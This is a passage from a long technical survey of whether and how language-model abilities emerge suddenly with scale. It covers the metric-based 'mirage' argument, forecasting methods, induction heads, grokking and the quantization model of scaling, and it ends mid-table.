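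The admission is therefore unconfirmed. Altman and Brockman may have said something close to it, but the wording is Losey's, and quoting it as theirs would be inaccurate. Losey also paraphrases them in two different ways. He writes in one place that they do not know why intelligence suddenly emerged, and in another that they are "not sure why it works", meaning scaling in general. Neither claim is the same as being unable to say which ability will come next. Their other statements support these three claims to very different degrees.

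### Not knowing why scaling works

Losey adds that even Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, did not quite understand the breakthrough. But Sutskever had said nearly the opposite at Stanford University on 26 April 2023. In the transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he calls the explanation for why the technology works "both simple and extremely beautiful". He starts from the fact that the human brain is intelligent and has a very large number of neurons. If artificial neurons are similar enough to biological ones, which he acknowledges is an assumption, then a large artificial network should be capable of similar things. He also argues that training the network to guess the next word accurately forces it to acquire something like understanding.

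This explains why someone might have expected large networks to become capable, but not why their loss follows a power law or what the exponent is. Sutskever described the field as partly an experimental science, "a little bit like biology".

Altman sounded even more confident on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release. He marvelled at what he called a law of science that lets developers predict "the level of intelligence you can expect" from given inputs. Asked whether it was really close to a science, he said it was "way more scientific than I ever would've dared to imagine". His remark about predicting intelligence overstated the published result, because OpenAI had forecast a loss and some pass rates, neither of which measures general intelligence. He added that, as in any new branch of science, researchers would find things that did not fit and would need better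 explanations.

Bill Gates published a conversation with Altman in January 2024, but they recorded most of it before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. According to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*, Gates said he was sure that people would understand the inner workings of these models within five years. Altman agreed, and said that in the history of technology people often make a discovery by experiment: "They have no idea what's going on, but it clearly works." He was talking about inventors in general, but he had just spoken of "the little bits we do understand" about the inside of the models, which suggests he thought the description partly fitted his own field.

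OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss without knowing what produces the pattern, because extending a curve requires only that the pattern be regular and the training method stay the same. Babylonian astronomers similarly predicted eclipses from cycles in their records without knowing how the Moon moves through space. But without a theory, OpenAI could not say in advance where the trend should bend beyond the existing data. It had to train the larger model to see whether its loss fell on the fitted curve.

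### Not knowing why an ability appears at a given scale

None of the leaders' transcribed remarks addresses this directly, though several are relevant. In an interview published in March 2023, Dwarkesh Patel, another podcaster, asked Sutskever how seriously he took scaling laws. Sutskever replied that they describe the accuracy of next-word prediction, and that connecting this to reasoning was "a whole separate challenge". He believed that there was a link, "but this link is complicated". Altman, speaking to Fridman, asked himself whether OpenAI understood everything about why the model does one thing and not another, and answered, "Certainly not always".

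Sutskever seems to have made the same distinction in the other interview that Losey describes, *What AI is Making Possible*, a video with Sven Strohband of the investment firm Khosla Ventures posted on 17 July 2023. According to a machine-made summary by Video Highlight, Sutskever said that scaling laws track measures such as next-word accuracy, and that emergent properties remain hard to predict from them. He was also reportedly amazed that neural networks work at all, and at how quickly their coding improved with scale. A machine-made summary is weak evidence of his exact meaning, but this one agrees with what he told Patel. Amazement that a skill improved so fast also falls short of Losey's claim that no one understands it.

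OpenAI could forecast the loss without any such understanding because, as Ganguli and colleagues had argued in 2022, any one skill accounts for only a tiny part of it. In *Intuitions on Language Models*, a 2024 talk he gave after moving from Google to OpenAI, Jason Wei illustrates this by writing a model's overall accuracy as a weighted sum of its accuracy on grammar and many other things, with grammar given a weight of only a thousandth.

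A sudden improvement in one skill can be too small to see in a model's overall loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, and that a larger model suddenly masters it, cutting the average loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The overall loss falls by 4.5 divided by 10,000, or 0.00045. For a model whose loss is about 0.9, that is a change of one part in 2,000, far too small to see on OpenAI's chart. The forecast would have looked equally accurate with or without the new skill, so its success is not evidence that individual skills improve smoothly.

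Researchers can sometimes find out after training what a network has learned. In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, then discovered a single unit inside it that tracked whether a review was favourable. The notes to the *Possible* episode link to the paper on this "sentiment neuron". The researchers had identified the part of the network responsible for an ability they had not trained it to have, but this did not tell them how large a network had to be before such a unit would form.

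### Not being able to say which ability comes next

Sutskever told Patel, "I'm sure really new surprising properties will come up". Patel asked whether anyone could predict what would appear at a given number of parameters. Sutskever thought some predictions about specific capabilities were possible, but that making them was "definitely not simple" and nobody could yet do it in fine detail. A month later at Stanford, he said he was certain that researchers would discover properties of deep learning that were "currently unknown".

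His answer to Patel closely matches the evidence from GPT-4. OpenAI could forecast a specific ability if it had named the ability beforehand, had a test for it, and had small models that sometimes passed, but it could not list the abilities it had no test for. Sutskever most wanted larger models to be reliable and controllable, but he did not forecast that they would be, and said only that it would be "very cool" if those properties emerged.

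Patel asked Sutskever for a concrete prediction from 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, that had since proved right or wrong. Sutskever couldn't remember one, but he remembered not wanting to bet against deep learning: "I don't know how, but it will figure it out." His confidence proved justified, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object to this kind of prediction because it doesn't specify an ability or a scale.

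OpenAI's leaders treated the gap as a safety problem. At Stanford, Sutskever said he wanted government rules under which developers carefully predict what a network will be able to do by the end of its training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says OpenAI planned to record forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

OpenAI relied partly on its users to discover what its models could do. Altman told Fridman that after each release the outside world helps OpenAI "discover things we cannot imagine", including new capabilities and weaknesses. On *Possible* he argued for releasing models gradually, so that people can find the benefits and harms while the stakes are still low, and Brockman said that OpenAI had learned a great deal from doing this for several years. Gradual release does uncover abilities that nobody had forecast,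 but the public is already using the system by then, which is much less tolerable when the new ability is breaking into computers than when it is writing rap lyrics.

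## 2023: the argument that sudden jumps come from the metric

Six weeks after GPT-4's release, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps catalogued in 2022 came from how people had scored the models. They accepted that larger models perform better, but argued that the choice of metric can make the improvement look abrupt or gradual even when the model outputs are the same.

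"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" defines an emergent ability as a change in performance that is both sharp and unpredictable. It attributes the apparent cases to metrics that distort a smooth improvement, tests with too few questions to detect a small model's rare successes, and evaluations that include too few large models.

### From loss to exact match

The argument starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters has this loss per token:

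loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative, so the loss falls as the model grows. Because loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct token, that probability is

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and it rises smoothly towards 1. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law only as an illustration, and any smooth decline in loss would serve.

Now suppose the answer has *L* tokens and the metric is exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and a mistake on one token doesn't affect the others, then

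accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L·(N/c)^α)

Token edit distance, by contrast, counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On average it is about L·(1 − p), which falls linearly as *p* rises. The two metrics compare as follows for a five-token answer.

| Probability of getting each token right | Exact match | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
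| 0.60 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.60 adds about 5 percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 26. Each increase reduces the edit distance by half a token.

The formula also explains why models must be larger to learn longer sums. Multiplying *L* by five multiplies −ln(accuracy) by five, so a model needs a lower loss per token, and therefore more parameters, to reach the same accuracy. With model size on a logarithmic axis, this moves the whole curve to the right without making it steeper. The steepness depends on *α*, which measures how fast the loss on the answer's own tokens falls. That loss can fall much faster than the average loss.

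Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. For example, a forgotten carry can spoil several digits at once. The formula describes a model that picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A model that instead always outputs the most probable token, like the three imaginary ones asked for 348 + 275, switches from wrong to right when the correct digit becomes more probable than the leading wrong one, which is another source of sudden jumps.

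### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

To test the argument, the Stanford team needed models it could query directly. It used four from the GPT-3 family that OpenAI offered to the public at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The team tested them on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

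When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump as models grew, but token edit distance on the same outputs improved steadily. With longer answers, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to answer length, as the formulas predict.

The team then enlarged the test sets, because a short test can miss rare successes. A model that gets each of five tokens right 20% of the time answers only about one question in 3,000 correctly. With more questions, all four models scored above chance on both tasks. This matters because the 2022 definition counts an ability as emergent only if smaller models lack it, and a small model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts does not lack the ability.

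The main objection to edit distance is that a nearly correct sum isn't useful. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 blog post, Wei argues that 38 is the only useful answer if you ask ChatGPT for 15 + 23, and that any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary. Miranda replied in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), that school examiners do give credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one. But scoring by edit distance is not much like an examiner's marking. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model answers 2724 when asked for 4237 + 5487, it is only one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000.

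These objections concern whether edit distance measures arithmetic skill. Even if it measures that skill poorly, it can still show that the models' outputs changed gradually, which is all the claim about sharpness requires.

A more serious weakness is that there are only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next. That is too few to show whether the curve is smooth or sharp. Berti and colleagues also find irregularities in the edit-distance curves, and criticize the paper for describing its formula as "qualitatively" matching the data without giving error bounds or a statistical test.

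They also object that the charts from the larger test sets have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. That is true, but Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that accuracy rises steeply, and their formula implies that it should.

### The survey of BIG-bench metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if jumps reflected real changes in the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric for a task. They could not query most of the other models with reported jumps, so they analysed published BIG-bench results. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergent abilities.

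They identified these cases with a score devised by the BIG-bench team, which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. According to Berti and colleagues, the paper counted only scores above 100, a threshold they consider too strict. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5, because the gap is 85 points and the median step is 10, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

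The cutoff doesn't matter much. The Stanford team also used the list of emergent tasks that Wei had compiled by hand, and found that these tasks appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics. More than 92% appeared under either exact string match or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise.

The 92% would be less striking if most BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. The team answers that BIG-bench often scores a task with several metrics, so jumps could have appeared under the others but mostly did not.

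They add that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few curves will look abrupt through noise alone. They estimate about a million combinations. The figures they give (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to only 88,000, but that is still enough to produce some jumps by chance.

Wei responds by citing tasks where the jump remains even with partial credit. Some partial-credit metrics are themselves abrupt, which weakens this evidence. BLEU, a common metric for translation, compares sequences of up to four words and multiplies the results together. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a small increase in the error rate per token made BLEU fall sharply. One well-known jump was in BLEU scores for French-to-English translation.

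Wei's other example is stronger. In the 2022 measurements, the loss on correct answers has a large kink on a task that involves transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet. The metric argument assumes that loss falls smoothly, so it can't explain this kink.

### Jumps produced on purpose

Researchers had not reported emergent abilities in computer vision, where the usual metrics are more forgiving. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tried to produce them by changing only the metric. Miranda told AIhub that this was the reverse of the arithmetic experiment, because it went from soft metrics to harsh ones.

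They trained a series of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR100, a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of images reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, this share stayed near zero for small networks and rose sharply for larger ones.

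In two other experiments, a network got credit only if it classified every image in a sequence correctly. As transformers got larger, their accuracy on individual handwritten characters from many alphabets rose gradually, but their score on whole sequences jumped. A family of older image-recognition networks showed the same pattern on handwritten digits.

The experiments show that a metric can produce a jump in networks that are improving smoothly, but they cannot show that this happened in any particular language model. The paper concludes only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

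### Multiple-choice questions

The formula p^L does not apply to multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rank the options. The metric can still make the score on a single question change abruptly, when the correct option becomes more probable than every other option. But this does not explain why so many questions change from wrong to right at around the same scale, which must happen for a benchmark's average to jump.

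Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on multiple-choice tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps. They replaced the grade with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. The jumps disappeared, though only on a handful of tasks.

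A model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at identifying correct answers. Suppose a model answers a four-option question by putting 0.7 on one option at random and 0.1 on each of the others. Its expected Brier score is 1.02. If it becomes less confident and gives every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, but its expected accuracy stays at 25%, the same as guessing.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. The Brier score improved from early on, but it did not beat 0.75, the score for uniform guessing, until the models reached a certain pretraining loss. Accuracy and the probability assigned to the correct option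 stayed flat until the same loss.

This is good evidence that a flat stretch can remain after a change to continuous metrics. It also agrees with the BIG-bench results of 2022, in which the probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually beyond the turning point instead of jumping, but this rise is just as hard to predict by extrapolating from the flat part of the curve. Some of the Stanford team reached a related conclusion a year later in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They found that the Brier score does not make multiple-choice results predictable, because these also depend on how much probability the wrong options receive.

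### Tasks that need every step right

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, accepts the mathematics of the metric argument but not the word "mirage". In his December 2023 essay *Emergent abilities and grokking*, published on Windows on Theory, he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of her jump increases steadily with training, while her chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to almost 100%.

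*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the argument in general form. If a model has a continuous score that grows with scale, but a benchmark reports only how often that score exceeds a threshold, smooth progress can look like a sudden jump.

Barak objects that many real tasks have such a hurdle built in. When a model reasons through a long problem, one wrong step can make the later steps wrong too. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the model solves the whole problem 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it solves it 90% of the time. Even if each step improves gradually, a person relying on the answer sees a large change in what the model can do.

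The same holds for dangerous abilities. A program that breaks into a computer either works or fails, and partial credit for a nearly working one is a poor measure of the harm it can do. Slides from a Stanford seminar, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), raise a similar doubt about whether the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities.

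### A smooth curve is not yet a forecast

The Stanford researchers' public statements about prediction went well beyond their results. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, quotes Schaeffer on artificial general intelligence: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo said that the transition was "much more predictable than people give it credit for".

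Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. All its smooth curves describe models that already existed. Forecasting from such a curve would require choosing the metric in advance, extending the curve to a larger model, and converting the result into the score that matters. Wei said that a smooth metric that allowed such forecasts would be very significant, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one for exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

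OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding performance was close to the actual result. OpenAI had fitted a power law in compute to −ln(pass rate), much as the Stanford formula treats −ln(accuracy) as a power law in model size. This worked on problems that small models could sometimes solve, but it can fail when they almost never succeed, as GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show.

If the formula is fitted to the models with 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, which got 0.15% and 0.90% of the sums right, it forecasts a score of about 3% for the model with 175 billion. That model actually scored 80.4%. If the formula is fitted instead to the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, it forecasts 82%. The second result may be partly luck, since it rests on two points. The smallest model's score, used in the first forecast, rests on only three correct answers out of 2,000. But the difference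 between the forecasts is large. −ln(accuracy) fell with an exponent of about 0.08 between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and about 0.94 above that. The formula forecasts very well from the later trend, but it can't be used to predict the change in trend.

The quantity that improves smoothly may also be one that nobody knows to measure. Barak and several colleagues trained networks to work out whether a hidden subset of the input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The error and the loss both fell abruptly during training, while the weights on the relevant bits grew gradually. The researchers could track those weights because they knew which bits mattered. For most real tasks, Windows on Theory argues, nobody knows how to break the task into predictable parts until a model has solved it. So even an exact forecast of a model's loss might not reveal which tasks it could do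 that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

Wei also points to tasks on which scores fall as models grow and then rise steeply, such as the betting task Hindsight Neglect. Exact match can make steady improvement look sudden, but it can't make it look like a decline, because if the probability of every correct token rises steadily, p^L rises too.

### Sampling until a small model succeeds

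Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the metric that people care about and measured it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice. If the model takes *K* attempts to reach *r* successes, its estimated pass rate is *r/K*. With a limit of 100,000 attempts on most tasks, they could detect pass rates that would appear as zero on a normal test.

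They trained two series of models, one on program code and one on code and ordinary text. They used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast from the average pass rate over the whole test and another by fitting a separate curve to each problem. They used the loss on the correct answer to help estimate the pass rate for problems that small models almost never solved.

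| Task | Training data | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from single problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (working out dates) | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emoji) | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

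The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues highlight is the relative error in the first row. The forecast from single problems was 19% too high on Emoji Movie, the only one of the three tasks that they describe as a standard example of emergence.

The results support the Stanford team's claim about short tests, because small models had low but measurable pass rates that rose steadily with size. They are weaker evidence on whether a jump can be forecast. The target model had only 1.6 times the parameters and about 2.5 times the training compute of the largest model used in the forecast, whereas OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute. The target also failed at least 94% of the time on every task, so its scores had not yet begun to jump.

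Another experiment by Hu and colleagues counts against the metric account. They tested the models on eight BIG-bench tasks that require following an unusual pattern, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the pass rate improved faster and faster compared with the formula, as GPT-3's addition scores had done. They call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the curve.

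They also prove that requiring several correct steps cannot cause this acceleration, though it can make accuracy rise steeply because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. Suppose each step follows the formula, but some steps improve faster than others. The steps that improve fastest soon stop causing failures, and the slowest one then limits performance on the whole task. Progress relative to the formula therefore slows down, or stays constant if every step improves at the same rate.

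Each of the eight tests had only 20 questions, and no model exceeded 2.4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues fitted the accelerating curves after the fact and did not forecast them. They suggest that larger models acquire a second, better internal method for the task, but describe their check of this idea as superficial. PassUntil also does not work for multiple-choice tests, where random guessing still succeeds one time in four.

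### Examples in the prompt

A separate challenge to the 2022 catalogue concerns the prompts rather than the scoring. Most of the reported abilities appeared with few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples. Lu and colleagues (2023) asked whether the models had acquired many separate abilities or one general ability to learn a task from examples, known as in-context learning.

According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four model families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing and showed no emergent abilities on 20 of the tasks. The two exceptions tested knowledge of Hinduism, which relies on memory, and the grammar of sentences with made-up words. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential to the apparent abilities, and that finetuning on instructions improves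 results without producing genuine reasoning.

If they are right, many of the surprising jumps come from one ability, in-context learning, and a single measure of it might help predict jumps on many tasks. This would not explain why that ability strengthens at a particular scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends removing the examples from the prompt as one of several checks on any claim of emergence.

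The conclusion does not hold for every task. Even without examples, the largest GPT-3 model got about a third of three-digit additions right, far more than guessing would. A model may also fail without examples only because it did not understand what was being asked, which is a failure of elicitation. Berti and colleagues doubt that the findings apply to later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. High scores alone cannot settle this, because a model could have learned in training what earlier ones took from the prompt. But they make it hard to maintain that language models can solve such problems only by imitating examples in the prompt.

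### What remained in dispute

By 2024 few researchers defended the simplest reading of the 2022 charts, that small models entirely lacked an ability and large ones suddenly had it. Exact-match scoring and short tests do exaggerate jumps. To support a claim that an ability appears suddenly, researchers now need a continuous metric and enough questions to detect rare successes.

Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that jumps still occur on one-step tasks and under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, also concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases. Researchers have observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during training. The review says it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change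 in a model's internal mechanisms. Later experiments found that identical training setups can give different results, which casts doubt on any curve drawn from one model per size.

The two sides disagreed less about unpredictability than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and Wei says he would welcome one that worked. Neither side had predicted what a larger model of a given scale would score on a specific task before that model existed.

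## From 2022: explanations of why an ability appears at a given scale

The choice of metric can explain why an improvement looks sudden, but not why a larger model learns something that a smaller one doesn't. Since 2022 researchers have looked for the cause by watching abilities form inside networks during training, and by building mathematical models of which skills a network learns first. Much of this work uses small networks trained on artificial problems, and only part of it covers language models trained on ordinary text.

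### Induction heads

The best-known case comes from language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens while the model processes the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a mechanism built from two such heads, called an induction head. If a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again later, the induction head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. It would do the same for an invented name, because it copies whatever followed last time.

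This takes two steps. A head in one layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a token marked this way and copies that token. The second step uses the result of the first, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers.

Researchers at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window. This change caused a small bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning.

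To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the network so that a single layer could do both steps. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. Removing the heads from small attention-only models removed almost all their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mainly correlational and in some cases rests on only 15 snapshots of training. A more general change, such as learning to combine the results of different layers, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

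The two-layer minimum is a rare example of a size threshold that follows from a known mechanism. But every model in the 2022 catalogue was far above it, and the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same in models of very different sizes. So induction heads don't explain why solved examples in the prompt helped the largest GPT-3 so much more than the smaller versions. If in-context learning is behind many of the reported abilities, as Lu and colleagues argued, something else must make it more useful in large models. Olsson and colleagues allow for this, since different mechanisms could produce the same gap at different sizes.

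They observed the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens but did not predict it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives the timing from theory in a toy setting. A two-layer network receives a list of labeled items and must give the label of one of them. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions such as all weights starting at zero, training changes the network in only 19 independent ways, however large it is. In experiments, only three of these mattered. For a network restricted to those three, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so a list twice as long takes about four times as long to learn. This predicts timing, but only for items that are random vectors, and it gives a rate of growth, not the number of tokens a language model would need.

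### Grokking and hidden progress

Some networks memorise their training examples first and learn to solve new ones only much later, a pattern called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training example right, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100%.

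Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network does this. It represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles, and scores every possible answer *c* with terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where *k* is a whole number, called a frequency. The term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore adds up the terms for five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer. When the researchers removed any of the five, performance fell. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

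They could then measure how far this method had developed at each point in the training run. One measure is the loss on the training examples after removing the five frequencies. It started to rise after about 1,400 passes, which showed that the network had begun to rely on the new method, although its ordinary loss on both old and new pairs stayed flat. The method was in place by about 9,400 passes. Over the next 4,600 passes, the network lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only then. The cause seems to be weight decay, a training rule that pushes weights towards zero and so favours the method that needs smaller weights.

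Barak's parity experiment had already shown gradual progress underlying an abrupt change, but his team knew beforehand which weights to watch. Nanda and colleagues found their measures by studying a finished network, and needed the network's five frequencies to calculate them. They therefore could not have used the measures to foresee the change during the first run, and they acknowledge having no general way to predict when such a change will come.

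The delay also depends on the training conditions. With enough data, accuracy on old and new pairs improved together, and without weight decay or a similar rule, the network did not grok. Grokking is a change over training time, but Berti and colleagues describe a theory that connects it to model size, in which memorising and generalising compete for a network's capacity, so having to memorise a lot delays generalisation. They consider this explanation largely theoretical, with limited evidence from real models.

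### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a comparable sequence in a model trained on ordinary text. They trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Its loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, at the same point in each of three runs with different random seeds.

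As the drop began, some of the model's attention heads abruptly started to focus on grammatically related words. When the model had to fill in the word "nests", for example, one head might attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". Shortly afterwards, the model got much better at telling a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Both changes remained abrupt under continuous metrics, so harsh scoring cannot explain them.

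The researchers then added a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended to grammatical neighbours. When they applied this penalty throughout training, the later improvement in grammar did not happen, which is good evidence that the internal structure was necessary for it. When they applied it for only the first 3,000 steps, the model was better than a normal one after 100,000 steps, but the advantage faded with longer training. They conclude that a simple strategy learned early can crowd out other useful ones.

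Tracking the attention heads would have given at most about 10,000 training steps of warning before the grammatical ability appeared, and only because linguists had already described which words in a sentence depend on each other. All the runs used one model size, so the experiment can't show whether a smaller BERT would have gone through the same change.

### Skills learned whole

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain how abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, which a network has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a method such as addition. They also assume that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the *k*-th most common one is needed with a probability proportional to k^−(α+1), a power law.

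Suppose that *α* is 1, so predicting text requires the second skill a quarter as often as the first, and the third skill a ninth as often. Each token depends on one skill, and the loss on it is 1 if the model lacks that skill and 0 if the model has it. The results below assume that each skill takes up a million parameters.

| Parameters | Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in loss from the last skill learned |
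|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0000006 |

After the first few skills, multiplying the parameters by ten divides the loss by about ten. On a task that depends on the 60th skill, a model with 59 million parameters fails completely and one with 60 million succeeds, yet the average loss falls only from 0.0102 to 0.0100. A loss curve made of thousands of such steps would look smooth.

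In general, the removable part of the loss falls in proportion to N^−α, where *N* is the number of parameters. A model learns a skill after about *τ/p* training tokens, where *τ* is the number of examples the skill needs and *p* is the share of tokens that depend on it. For example, a skill that needs 1,000 examples and affects one token in 10 million would appear after about 10 billion tokens. This formula could provide the kind of forecast that was missing in 2022, but nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text with their frequencies.

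Michaud and colleagues could make such a list for a toy dataset, which they built from 500 versions of the parity problem. Some versions were much more common than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. Small networks learned each version abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the overall loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data has the right structure.

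To see whether ordinary text has that structure, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, as the hypothesis predicts. On most it fell at several sizes, and they suggest that those tokens depend on several skills. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any falling curve can be written as a sum of small steps. They also used the models' gradients, the directions in which training would shift the weights, to sort tokens into skills automatically. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed the expected power law, a result they call tentative.

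The model makes one testable numerical prediction, which is that if the exponent for parameters is *α*, the exponent for data should be *α/(α + 1)*. Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 implies 0.071 for data, but Kaplan's team measured 0.095. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies 0.26, and the measured value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quantization model predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, makes the two exponents equal. This seems closer to published results, though *Physics of Skill Learning* doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

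### Tasks that need several skills

Many tasks require several skills. To solve a physics problem, for example, a model might have to understand the question, recall the right formula and do the arithmetic. In this invented example, each model has ten times as many parameters as the one before, and its chance of solving the problem is the product of its chances of getting each part right.

| Model | Understands the question | Recalls the formula | Does the arithmetic | Solves the problem |
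|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 10% | 4% |
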